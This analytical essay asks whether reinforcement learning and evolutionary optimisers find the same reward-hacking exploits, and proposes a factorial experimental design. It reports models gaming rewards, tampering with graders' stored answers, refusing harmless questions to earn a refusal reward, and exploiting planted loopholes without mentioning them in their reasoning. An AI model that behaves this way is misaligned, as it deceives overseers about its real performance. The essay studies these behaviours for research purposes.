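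The number of runs is small. Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" hacked. They report a standard deviation for both affected settings, so at least two of the four runs in each must have avoided hacking. This suggests that two to four of these eight GRPO runs hacked, compared with none of 12 evolution strategy runs (four at each of three noise levels). If all 20 runs had been equally likely to hack, the chance that only GRPO runs hacked would be about 15% with two hacked runs, 5% with three and 1% with four.

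The result also depends on how the researchers tuned GRPO. At the two lowest of four learning rates, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the base model's, whatever the penalty. Only a high learning rate with a weak penalty brought most answers close to the maximum reward, and this often damaged the model. However, GRPO with β = 0.0167 did not hack, and it scored almost as well as the best evolution strategy setting. Testing only that value would have shown no difference in hacking between the methods.

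A KL penalty also changes the objective, so the fairest comparison is between an evolution strategy and GRPO without the penalty (β = 0). Hoy and colleagues turned the penalty off for this reason when they compared the two methods' accuracy.

### Noise in the parameters or in the words

Qiu and colleagues propose two reasons why evolution strategies might hack less. The first is that GRPO samples each word or piece of a word separately, so every position in an answer is another chance to produce a symbol that happens to earn reward. In their evolution strategy, a single draw of parameter noise determines the whole answer.

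This holds only because each perturbed copy used greedy decoding and gave its most probable answer. Suppose the base model starts an answer with a certain nonsense symbol once in 10,000 tries. A GRPO run generates 60,000 answers, so it would produce the symbol about six times even if training never made it more common, whereas the perturbed copies might never produce it. The difference in hacking may therefore come from decoding, and an evolution strategy that sampled its answers would help to show whether it does. (Both methods' final models were tested on sampled answers, so decoding differed only during training.)

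Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, give some theoretical support for the idea that the two kinds of noise suit different exploits. They calculated how many samples are enough to get within a tolerance ε of a point where the objective is flat. For a policy with d parameters, p numbers in each action and H steps per episode, the limits grow in proportion to:

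noise in the parameters: d² / ε³

noise in the actions: p² · H⁴ / ε⁴

Doubling the episode length multiplies the second limit by 16 and leaves the first unchanged. Action noise should therefore do relatively well at finding exploits that take only a step or two, such as printing one symbol, while parameter noise should do relatively well in long episodes. But the limits apply to reaching a flat point, which may not be an exploit. They are also a poor guide to language models. The first grows with the square of the number of parameters, yet Qiu and colleagues trained billions of parameters with only 30 copies at a time.

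The second proposed reason is that averaging over a neighbourhood of parameters penalises fragile solutions, and Qiu and colleagues think that hacked models are usually fragile. They cite an earlier experiment on a network of nearly 167,000 parameters, in which policies from an evolution strategy withstood parameter noise better than policies from a method that optimised a single policy.

This may not apply to nonsense symbols. A model that has learned to give one symbol a probability of nearly 1 for every question would probably still do so after a little noise was added. A researcher could test this by adding the evolution strategy's noise to a GRPO-trained model that has learned the exploit, then scoring the result. If the score stayed high, fragility would not explain why the evolution strategy avoided the exploit.

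Qiu and colleagues also suggest that parameter noise smooths out a jagged reward, which makes the search more stable, but they acknowledge that direct evidence for this is still missing. Their paper first appeared in September 2025, and neither its February 2026 version nor their later poster provides that evidence.

### Three algorithms and one rewarded phrase

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with two related policy-gradient methods, RLOO and DAPO. They trained models on questions about images, including some questions the models should refuse. For a stress test, they used a reward that gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request". Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored 1 point, everything else scored −1, and responses longer than 15 words lost points.

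A larger model then judged whether each of 500 test answers was a hack. Models trained with GRPO hacked in 48% to 53% of answers at all three sizes, and those trained with RLOO in 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate was close to RLOO's in the model with 2 billion parameters, at 67.2%, but fell to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion, where it was slightly lower than GRPO's.

This experiment could hardly have revealed different exploits, because one sentence received a far higher reward than anything else. The judge also used a single label for every kind of hack, including needless refusals and irrelevant answers. The rates are difficult to interpret as degrees of collapse because the judge did not count correct refusals of risky questions as hacks. A model that gave the rewarded sentence every time would still have a rate well below 100% if many of the questions were risky.

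Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rates to the way it scales rewards. Suppose one of eight sampled answers contains the rewarded sentence and scores 5, while the other seven score −1. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers, so the rewarded one gets an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO subtracts the average of all eight and divides by their standard deviation, which gives 5.25/1.98, about 2.6. If the rewarded answer scored 50 instead, RLOO's advantage would rise to 51 and GRPO's would stay at about 2.6.

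This may make GRPO slower to hack without making it less likely to hack eventually. In the smallest model, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest, and training lasted only two passes through 500 examples. Yao and colleagues also gave RLOO and DAPO the learning rate they used for GRPO. RLOO's larger advantages can act like a higher learning rate, so the methods might have hacked at more similar rates if each had been tuned separately.

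The change in ranking is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues report one rate for each algorithm and model size, without showing how much it varies across seeds. With 500 test answers, each rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points even for a single trained model. DAPO's 22-point fall is much larger than that, but its lead over GRPO in the largest model may be due to chance.

In the study's other experiments on these questions, which used only GRPO, changing the reward produced a new kind of hack. One reward favoured refusals, and models learned to refuse harmless questions. Another favoured naming objects in the image, and models mentioned objects without using them to answer the question. This is some evidence for the reward explanation, because the exploit changed while the algorithm and the type of model stayed the same.

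### Loopholes in simulated regulations

A task with many possible exploits is a better test of whether algorithms find different kinds of exploit. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory systems. In each, a language model reads the rules and the scoring system and proposes a strategy in plain language, and a second model works out the consequences and scores them. The rules in 32 of the systems come from real regulations that regulators later amended to try to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and checked which of the old loopholes each method found.

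They compared reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, with best-of-n sampling and an evolutionary search in which a language model recombines and alters a population of candidates. All the methods could generate the same number of strategies. The share of known loopholes that each found was:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Invented regulations in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
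| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

No method was best throughout. On the real regulations, reinforcement learning and best-of-n must have found some of the same loopholes, because their shares of the known loopholes add up to 115%. The overlap is at least 15% of the known loopholes, and could be as high as 53.8% if reinforcement learning found everything that best-of-n did. As a share of the loopholes that either method found, the overlap could be anywhere from 15% to 88%, so the two methods may have found mostly the same loopholes or mostly different ones. A list of the loopholes each method found would settle the question, especially alongside the overlap between repeated runs of the same method.

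The methods' strategies show some signs of differing in kind. A language model rated the strategies for real regulations on a scale from 1 to 4. It rated those from evolutionary search as more severe than those from reinforcement learning (2.95 against 1.93) but less feasible (1.91 against 2.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that the evolutionary search was inventing institutional details. If the simulator rewarded those details, the search was partly exploiting the simulator rather than the regulations.

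The number of loopholes counted also depends on how the researchers label them. One reinforcement learning strategy for buying cheap air tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its system, so two methods could appear to share nine loopholes when each had produced only one broad plan. In a separate test, the researchers added rules over several rounds to block strategies from different methods. Many of the evolutionary strategies that had looked independent soon failed together, which suggests they relied on the same few flaws.

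The methods also received different feedback. After each round of reinforcement learning, the researchers turned every successful exploit into a rule against it and added the rule to the prompt. This pushed the search towards loopholes it hadn't used yet, while best-of-n received no such rules. The rules alone don't explain why reinforcement learning found more loopholes in the real regulations, because repeated prompting with the same kind of feedback but no training found only 42.8%. But they make it harder to tell which exploits each method would favour without them.

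Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can also find different exploits simply because one searches for longer. In the previous section's example, exploit A earns 0.8 and appears in 1% of the base model's answers, while B earns 1 and appears in 0.01%. Best-of-n with 100 draws returns A about 63% of the time and B only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning ends up producing B if it runs for long enough and samples B often enough to reinforce it. This disagreement comes from the search budget, not from a difference in which exploits the methods favour, because best-of-n with 50,000 draws would return B more than 99% of the time.

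### Unusual gaits

In an older case, Salimans and colleagues saw sideways and backwards gaits with an evolution strategy but never with TRPO. This is closer to a difference in kind, and they took it as a sign that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways.

Whether the gaits are exploits depends on what the designers wanted. A humanoid that walks backwards can cover the required distance, which is enough if any form of walking is acceptable. If the designers wanted a normal human walk, the humanoid has exploited a reward that doesn't depend on which way it faces.

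The difference in gaits could also have other explanations. TRPO might also produce these gaits, but too rarely for a small number of runs to show them. Mania and colleagues later ran random search with 100 seeds and found a similar variety of gaits, which shows how much one method can vary from run to run. Salimans and colleagues also allowed the evolution strategy up to ten times as much data as TRPO to reach the same performance. For some of the robot tasks, they restricted the evolution strategy to a fixed set of commands because this encouraged more varied behaviour, so the action space could account for some of the variety in those tasks.

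### Rewards debugged against one algorithm

Algorithms can also appear to differ because the designers developed the reward with only one of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A designer who works this way trains an agent, adjusts the reward based on what it does, and repeats, so the finished reward may work well only with the algorithm the designer used.

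Booth and colleagues used a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions written by experts.

One of these reward functions led to 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a possible million during training, under an algorithm called DDQN, and 107 under another called A2C. The difference was smaller but still clear when they repeated the test with 30 new runs of each. They also ranked the reward functions by how well each algorithm did with them, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs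 of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C.

Changing a single setting could have a similar effect. With one reward function, the algorithm Q-learning did several times better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99. Two algorithms with different default discount factors may therefore behave differently for a reason unrelated to how they search.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design rewards for this task. Of the 22 whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted. Some of the submitted rewards could also be exploited. Under one, the best policy was to stay by the water and drink forever.

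The study measured performance in a single grid world, not which exploits the algorithms found. But the same process could easily create a false difference in hacking. Suppose a reward has five flaws, and its designer tests it with PPO and repairs the four that PPO exploits. An evolution strategy might then find the fifth and look more prone to hacking than PPO. If the designer had debugged the reward with the evolution strategy, PPO might have hacked instead. A researcher can avoid this bias by comparing the algorithms on the original reward, or by putting equal effort into debugging it with each algorithm.

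## Which reported cases of convergence survive these checks?

The best-known evidence that evolutionary search and reinforcement learning find the same exploits comes from pairs of anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues give two pairs. In the first, *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) and *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) both report simulated bodies that grow tall and score by falling over. The second pair is two robots that move without using their feet, one produced by MAP-Elites and the other by PPGA, which combines quality-diversity search with a policy-gradient method.

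In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained language models on them with RLOO and GRPO. In another case, GenProg and FunSearch, two systems that search for programs, produced programs that tampered with the correct answers in their graders.

| | Falling bodies | Footless walking | Planted loopholes | Tampering with answers |
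|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | Genetic algorithm; population-based REINFORCE | MAP-Elites; PPGA | RLOO; GRPO | Evolved code edits; programs written by a language model |
| Simulator or task | Different physics engines | Different robots | Same kind of task and grader | Different tasks and graders |
| What the search could vary | Body and movement in both | Movement | Text | Programs that could reach the stored answers |
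| Starts and endings | Upright start, and the fall counts | Falling over doesn't end the episode | Prompts from the same source | Not comparable |
| Network or base model | Different small networks | Different controllers | Same base model | A language model in FunSearch only |
| Selection rule | Highest score overall | Highest score for each level of foot contact | Answers that beat their group's average | Closest match to the stored answers |
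| Similarity of the exploits | Close | Loose | Not measured | Loose |
| What the agreement supports | Rewarding forward movement can favour falling in more than one simulator | Both robots can move without their feet | Two very similar algorithms can both learn to hack | Unrelated searches can both tamper with a grader |

### Tall bodies that fall over

Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and the small networks that controlled them. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

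A creature scored on its average speed can do well by being tall and falling over. If a rigid pole of height h tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds, a 10-metre pole averages 0.5 metres per second and a 40-metre pole averages 2. The score rises with height, even if the creature never learns to walk. This doesn't depend on a simulator error, because tall objects fall over in the real world too.

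Ha used one search to set both the leg dimensions and the network weights of a two-legged walker. In the main experiments, each dimension had to stay within 75% of its original value. Without that limit, the search usually produced longer rear legs, which let the walker tumble further along the course. With a different way of scaling the dimensions, the search produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit.

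Dharna and colleagues count this as reinforcement learning, as Ha's title does. But the method adds its noise to the parameters, not to the actions. It draws each parameter w from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, runs whole episodes, and changes the mean by:

Δμ = (α / N) · Σ Rᵢ · (wᵢ − μ) / σ²

Here N is the number of copies and Rᵢ is the score of copy i. If we write wᵢ as μ + σεᵢ, this becomes (α / Nσ) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ, which is the evolution strategy update from the first section. The main difference is that Ha's method also learns σ. Ha points out the connection and notes that the method of Salimans and colleagues is closely based on the same 1992 algorithm.

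The two cases therefore compare a genetic algorithm with something very close to an evolution strategy. Sims copied, mutated and combined the fittest designs, which could produce entirely new bodies, while Ha's search could only resize the parts of an existing body. But neither method explores by sampling actions, as ordinary policy-gradient methods do. Ha left it to future work to compare the bodies that different reinforcement learning algorithms produce.

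This is still the best of the four cases. A shared simulator bug is unlikely, because Sims used a three-dimensional simulator and Ha used the two-dimensional physics engine Box2D. However, both tasks rewarded forward movement, let the search choose the body's height, and counted the initial fall. Sims stopped the exploit by letting each body settle before measuring its movement, and Ha prevented it by limiting the body's dimensions. Neither had to stop rewarding forward movement, so the exploit depended on the rest of the setup as well as on the reward.

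A related experiment gives more direct evidence that the reward matters, because the reward changed while the simulator stayed the same. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah evolved creatures to jump, using another simulator. When the score was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, some creatures were tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Evolution again produced a tall body, this time a heavy head on a long pole, but it kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted.

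### Walking without feet

Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they first used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of simulated gaits. They sorted the gaits into cells by the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait in each cell. Lehman and colleagues recount that the team expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

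Batra and colleagues used PPGA on a simulated humanoid and also sorted its gaits by how long each foot touched the ground. Normally the episode ends if the humanoid's torso drops too low. When they removed this rule, the humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its hands and torso in the air.

Both teams had therefore asked for many kinds of gait, including ones with as little foot contact as possible. If each foot's contact time has five levels, the six-legged robot's grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, one of which is for gaits that don't use the feet. As in any such grid, the gait that fills that cell can be much slower than ordinary walking.

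The agreement shows that both robots can move without their feet and that both searches were thorough enough to discover this. It is almost no evidence that a reward for speed favours such gaits, because neither collection compares the speed of the footless gaits with that of the best gaits elsewhere in the grid.

The exploits also match only under a loose description, since one robot used its elbows and the other its hips. It isn't clear that they are exploits, because a robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues call them exploits, but Lehman and colleagues list elbow-walking among the legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations.

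### Loopholes that researchers planted

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE, a method for detecting models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In one version of their mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. One of the programming graders accepted any program that contained the word "else".

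TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, makes it answer immediately, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The score is the area under this curve. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost from the start, so its score is close to 1, while one that needs its full reasoning scores much lower. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLOO, the score rose sharply once the model began to hack, and the same happened with GRPO.

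This was a reasonable way to check that the detector works with more than one algorithm, but it is weak evidence that the algorithms converged on the same exploit. A TRACE score measures how early a model can get the reward, not how it does so. The single-exploit problem also applies here, because the planted loophole left little room for the algorithms to find different exploits.

Wang and colleagues also kept training each model until it hacked. They counted a model as hacking if it had access to a loophole and earned more reward than a model trained without the loophole. Their results therefore can't show how often either algorithm would have produced hacking in a fixed amount of training.

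RLOO and GRPO are also very similar, apart from the scaling difference described in the previous section. Both multiply the gap between an answer's reward and its group's average by a positive number, which is n / (n − 1) for RLOO with n answers and 1 divided by the standard deviation for GRPO. Given the same group of answers, they therefore reinforce and discourage the same ones, and differ only in how strongly. With the same base model and the same loophole, it would be surprising if only one of them produced a model that hacks.

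But even a planted loophole can lead to more than one behaviour. With the grader that accepted negative numbers, the model worked out an answer of 22 in one run and submitted −22. In another run, it tried several values and settled on −1. These are the same exploit if the label is "submits a negative number", but not if it describes how the model chose the number.

### Programs that changed the correct answers

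GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, a program scored well if its output was close to the correct output stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the grader gave perfect scores when they were missing. As described earlier, one of FunSearch's programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it.

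GenProg and FunSearch have less in common than any other pair in the table. GenProg repaired software, FunSearch looked for mathematical constructions, and only FunSearch used a language model to write its programs. The most important thing they shared was that the programs could access the answers the grader compared their output with. Both exploits would probably have been impossible if the graders had hidden those answers from the programs.

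The deletion may have been an accident that the search never refined. Once the files were gone, every other program in the population also got a perfect score, so the program that deleted them had no advantage. Dharna and colleagues don't report how often FunSearch changed its stored answer, so it is also hard to know whether that search favoured tampering.

The match is also less striking because there were several exploits to compare on each side. Lehman and colleagues describe three for GenProg. The two not involved in the match were returning an empty list, which counted as correctly sorted, and sleeping forever to stay within a limit on computing time. The account of FunSearch mentions about five kinds of trick, which gives about 15 possible pairs. If each of 15 pairs had a 5% chance of looking alike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one match would be 54%.

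### What the collections leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues also looked for surprising cases. A robot that learned to walk normally would therefore not appear in either collection. We also don't know how many unconstrained runs Ha tried for the falling walker, although Ha reports ten runs for each of the main experiments.

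Selective reporting can make a rare coincidence look typical. Suppose two optimisers find the same exploit in only 5% of comparisons, and researchers report half of the matches but only 1% of the mismatches. Matches then make up 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%, of the reported comparisons.

The reports aren't fully independent of each other either. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise the first collection and co-wrote the second. Ha cites the first collection, which includes the story of Sims's falling creatures, and thanks Clune for feedback. Someone who knows that story is more likely to find a falling walker interesting and write about it. This makes a matching pair more likely to appear in print, though it doesn't make the exploit any less real.

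The newer collection also contains cases in which different algorithms did not find the same exploit, though its authors don't discuss them as evidence against convergence. In one, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack, using an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. The agent learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then took on random appearances, and the task counted as complete when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Algorithms previously tested on this task had not found the trick.

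In the other case, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from models that had learned to imitate human players. An agent that started from a general model learned to use a glitch that made items appear in its inventory without crafting them, which still earned the reward, but an agent that started from a model specialised in the first few minutes of play did not. The choice of pretrained model seems to have determined whether the agent got stuck on the exploit.

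### Why anecdotes are enough for the modest claim

Selection is much less of a problem for the modest claim that many kinds of optimiser hack rewards. One well-documented case is enough to show that a given kind of optimiser can do it, whatever happened in the missing runs. Both collections were based heavily on first-hand accounts, and attempts were made to check the facts.

The cases also extend beyond simulators and reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search on a physical circuit board to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search instead produced a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. In another case, a system called CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph, so it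 hid the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

Dharna and colleagues go further, writing that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits". To support that claim about frequency, one would need to know how many comparisons produced no match. A contest could be a better source than a collection of anecdotes, because it has a list of entrants. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to finish the game. Checking every entry would show how many agents did something else, and whether those that stayed on the early levels used different algorithms from one another.

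## How can an experiment separate the explanations?

To find out why optimisers agree, a researcher has to keep the reward function fixed and change the other things they share. Published comparisons often do the opposite. When Wang and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO, for example, they kept the same loophole and base model, so either could have caused the agreement. A more informative experiment could go like this:

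1. Write down the rule for labelling exploits and test it on trial runs that won't count.
2. Run each optimiser several times in the original setup, and measure how often its runs agree with each other and with the other optimiser's.
3. Choose a replacement for each shared component, and run every optimiser with every combination of old and new components. Statisticians call this crossing the factors.
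4. Give the finished runs to people who don't know which optimiser produced them, and have them label the exploits.
5. If an exploit disappears after a change, replay it in the changed setup and score it.
6. Start each optimiser from the other's exploit and see whether it stays there.

### Labels before results

The labelling rule comes first because it can greatly affect the result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models on programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. A stricter set of tests flagged these programs but also rejected some correct ones, so Zhang needed a rule for deciding which were really wrong. In a preplanned blind check of 24 labels, 8 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A second check also failed, because evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels. Zhang then applied written rules to all 2,821 flagged answers from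 one model. As the rules improved, the share that counted as really wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. If a researcher labelled two optimisers' runs under different versions of such rules, the labelling alone could make the optimisers appear to differ by 20 percentage points.

The labellers should see the runs in random order, without file names or anything else that identifies the optimiser. Otherwise, someone who expects the optimisers to agree may give two borderline behaviours the same label. Afterwards, the researcher can ask the labellers to guess which optimiser produced each run. If they do much better than chance, the labelling was not really blind.

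### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that both optimisers found the same exploit in the original setup, and that the researcher then changes one component but keeps the reward function the same.

| Component changed | If the reward is responsible | If this component is responsible | Can the change alter the exploit's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Both still find the exploit | Both usually abandon it | Yes |
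| Action space | Both still find it if the new commands allow it | Both find it less often or can't perform it | Yes, if the commands change how precisely or how long the policy can act |
| Starting states | Both still find it | Both switch to another behaviour | Yes, because the average covers different starts |
| Architecture | Both still find it | The exploit changes with the network | No, if the new network can produce the same actions |
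| Base model | Both still find it | Each base model leads to its own exploit | No, if the model only writes an answer |

An exploit that survives one of these changes could still come from another shared component, so the researcher has to change each of them.

Repairing the reward can make an exploit disappear whatever caused it. For the robot that used a simulator bug to fling itself forward, a large enough penalty for flinging makes walking the better choice again, even though the bug made the exploit possible. Both explanations predict that the exploit will disappear, so its disappearance is little evidence for one over the other.

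Zhang's main experiment changed only the reward. One group of runs used the original tests and the other used the stricter ones, with the same starting model, problems and seeds. The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, and the stricter tests stopped rewarding many of the wrong programs. But the tendency to write those programs came from the base models. Of the 11 persistent, rewarded errors Zhang examined, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted answers as among the trained models'.

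### Replays and cross-starts

An exploit can disappear because it no longer outscores the intended behaviour, or because the optimisers no longer find it. The replay test described earlier for simulators and action spaces can distinguish these explanations after any change. If flinging still outscores walking in the changed setup, the optimisers failed to find it, whereas if it scores less, the change removed its advantage.

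A saved policy can also fail in a new setup because of a small mismatch, such as slightly different friction. Before concluding that the exploit no longer yields a high reward, the researcher should adjust the policy to reproduce the old movement as closely as possible. A successful replay is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because one success shows that the exploit is still possible.

If the two optimisers find different exploits, cross-starting can show why. The researcher starts optimiser B from the policy that optimiser A found, and A from the policy that B found. If B stays at A's exploit, it probably just hadn't reached it before. If B leaves, it may be maximising something slightly different. For instance, an evolution strategy may leave an exploit that works only at one exact parameter setting, while a policy-gradient method stays there.

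Restarting can disturb a policy, because the optimiser loses its running averages and any estimate of future reward. The researcher should therefore also restart A from its own exploit. If A leaves too, B's departure doesn't show a difference between them. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) used shared starting points to compare different settings of the same algorithm. They divided training into four phases and began each later phase by restarting every setting from one saved policy.

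An optimiser may also stay at an exploit only because the reward gives it no signal to change. In GRPO, this happens when every answer in a group uses the exploit and earns the same reward, because no answer then scores above or below the group's average. A better test starts from a model that uses the exploit in about half of its answers and measures whether that share rises or falls.

### Sixteen cells or eight

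Suppose a robot earns reward for distance travelled plus a survival bonus. It can exploit this reward by using a bug in the simulator to fling itself, or by standing still to collect the bonus. A researcher tests policy gradients and an evolution strategy with two simulators, two action spaces (torques and target angles) and two networks with the same number of parameters, one shallow and one deep. A full factorial design covers all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells, and ten seeds in each cell make 160 runs.

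Changing one component at a time would take fewer runs, but it can miss a cause. Suppose the simulator and the action space each have a feature that makes the exploit easy to find. If the researcher replaces just one of them, the exploit survives because of the other. The reward then appears to be responsible, and only a run with both replaced would show that it isn't.

The effect of a component can also depend on the optimiser, which statisticians call an interaction. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, found one in simulated auctions. When bidders used learning algorithms called contextual bandits, sellers earned less if the winner paid their own bid rather than the second-highest bid. When bidders used algorithms that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, sellers earned more if the winner paid their own bid. Testing only one kind of algorithm would have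 led to the wrong advice for the other.

A researcher can halve the work by running only 8 of the 16 cells. In the standard method, each factor has the value +1 or −1, and the researcher keeps the cells where the four values multiply to +1. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that some effects then become aliased, meaning that the researcher can't tell them apart using the data. Here, an interaction between the optimiser and the simulator would look the same as one between the action space and the network. The separate effect of each factor is safer because designs of this kind can keep those effects from being aliased with any interaction between two factors, as *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) notes.

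For studying shared exploits, however, the standard half has a worse problem: the rule determines the optimiser once the researcher has chosen the simulator, action space and network. The two optimisers never run in the same setup, so the researcher can't measure how often they find the same exploit in a given setup.

It is better to ignore the optimiser when choosing the half, and keep the setups where the values for the simulator, action space and network multiply to +1. Both optimisers then run in four of the eight setups, so the researcher can compare the optimisers directly and see how each component changes the difference between them. But the effect of the simulator alone cannot be told apart from an interaction between the action space and the network, so a surprising result would need extra runs to interpret.

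Running only half of a full design can be worth the lost information. *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014) tested a full design of 16 simulations and a half design of 8. Some effects were less statistically significant in the half design, but it still gave some information about interactions and needed only three more simulations than changing one factor at a time.

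### An invented result

The counts below are invented. Each entry gives the number of runs out of ten that ended in flinging, standing still and neither.

| Simulator | Commands | Network | Policy gradients | Evolution strategy | Match rate between optimisers | Average match rate within optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Torques | Shallow | 9 / 0 / 1 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 72% | 71% |
| Old | Torques | Deep | 8 / 0 / 2 | 9 / 0 / 1 | 72% | 71% |
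| Old | Target angles | Shallow | 8 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 37% | 49% |
| Old | Target angles | Deep | 7 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 / 1 | 33% | 44% |
| New | Torques | Shallow | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0 / 3 / 7 | 6% | 4% |
| New | Torques | Deep | 0 / 2 / 8 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 4% | 2% |
| New | Target angles | Shallow | 1 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 8 / 2 | 48% | 48% |
| New | Target angles | Deep | 0 / 7 / 3 | 0 / 7 / 3 | 49% | 47% |

In the original setup, shown in the first row, the two optimisers agree with each other about as often as repeated runs of either one do. With the new simulator, flinging falls from 80% to 5% of policy-gradient runs and from 60% to 2.5% of evolution strategy runs. If flinging scores less than walking when replayed in the new simulator, the old simulator was at least part of the cause.

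With target angles, the optimisers find the same exploit more often in the new simulator than in the old one, but that exploit is now standing still. Match rates alone would not show this change, so the researcher has to report which exploit the runs share as well as how often they match.

The design also allows a direct test of the strong claim that the reward determines the exploit. Averaged over the eight setups, a policy-gradient run and an evolution strategy run in the same setup match 40% of the time. If the two runs come from setups that differ in simulator, action space and network, they match only 7% of the time. They still share the reward function, so it can't explain most of the agreement by itself. (Part of the fall occurs because runs with torques in the new simulator rarely find either exploit.)

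With target angles in the old simulator, the match rate between the optimisers is about 12 percentage points below the average rate within them. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap this large. The researcher shuffles the optimiser labels among the 20 runs in each of the two setups, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. If the optimisers behave alike, the labels are arbitrary and the real gap should be typical of the shuffled ones. For these counts, 2.9% of all possible shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one.

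This is weaker evidence than it seems if the researcher also tested the other three combinations of simulator and action space. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, the threshold is 1.25%, and 2.9% doesn't meet it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false, when a study tests many related hypotheses.

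A regression can estimate how much the action space matters to each optimiser. Using only the 80 runs in the old simulator, where flinging is common enough to vary, let y be 1 if a run ends in flinging and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 for the evolution strategy and G be 1 for target angles:

y = 0.85 + 0 · E − 0.10 · G − 0.40 · E · G

With torques, both optimisers fling in 85% of runs. Switching to target angles lowers that rate by 10 percentage points for policy gradients and by 50 for the evolution strategy. The last coefficient is the interaction, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.04. The action space probably affects the evolution strategy more, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Cross-starting would be a good next step because it would show whether the evolution strategy keeps flinging with target angles once it has reached that behaviour.

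Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, but the standard version fails when an exploit never occurs in some group of runs. In this example, the evolution strategy never flings with target angles in the new simulator, so a model with every interaction would produce infinite coefficients.

### How many seeds?

Suppose an exploit occurs in 80% of runs in one setup and 20% in another. Fisher's exact test asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the setups had the same rate. The chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is:

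| Seeds per setup | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 81% |
| 20 | 96% |

Three seeds per condition can never be enough, because even three exploits against none gives p = 0.10. The usual 80% chance of detection requires twelve. Ten per cell can still be enough in a factorial design, because many comparisons combine cells. In the example, comparing the two simulators uses 80 runs on each side.

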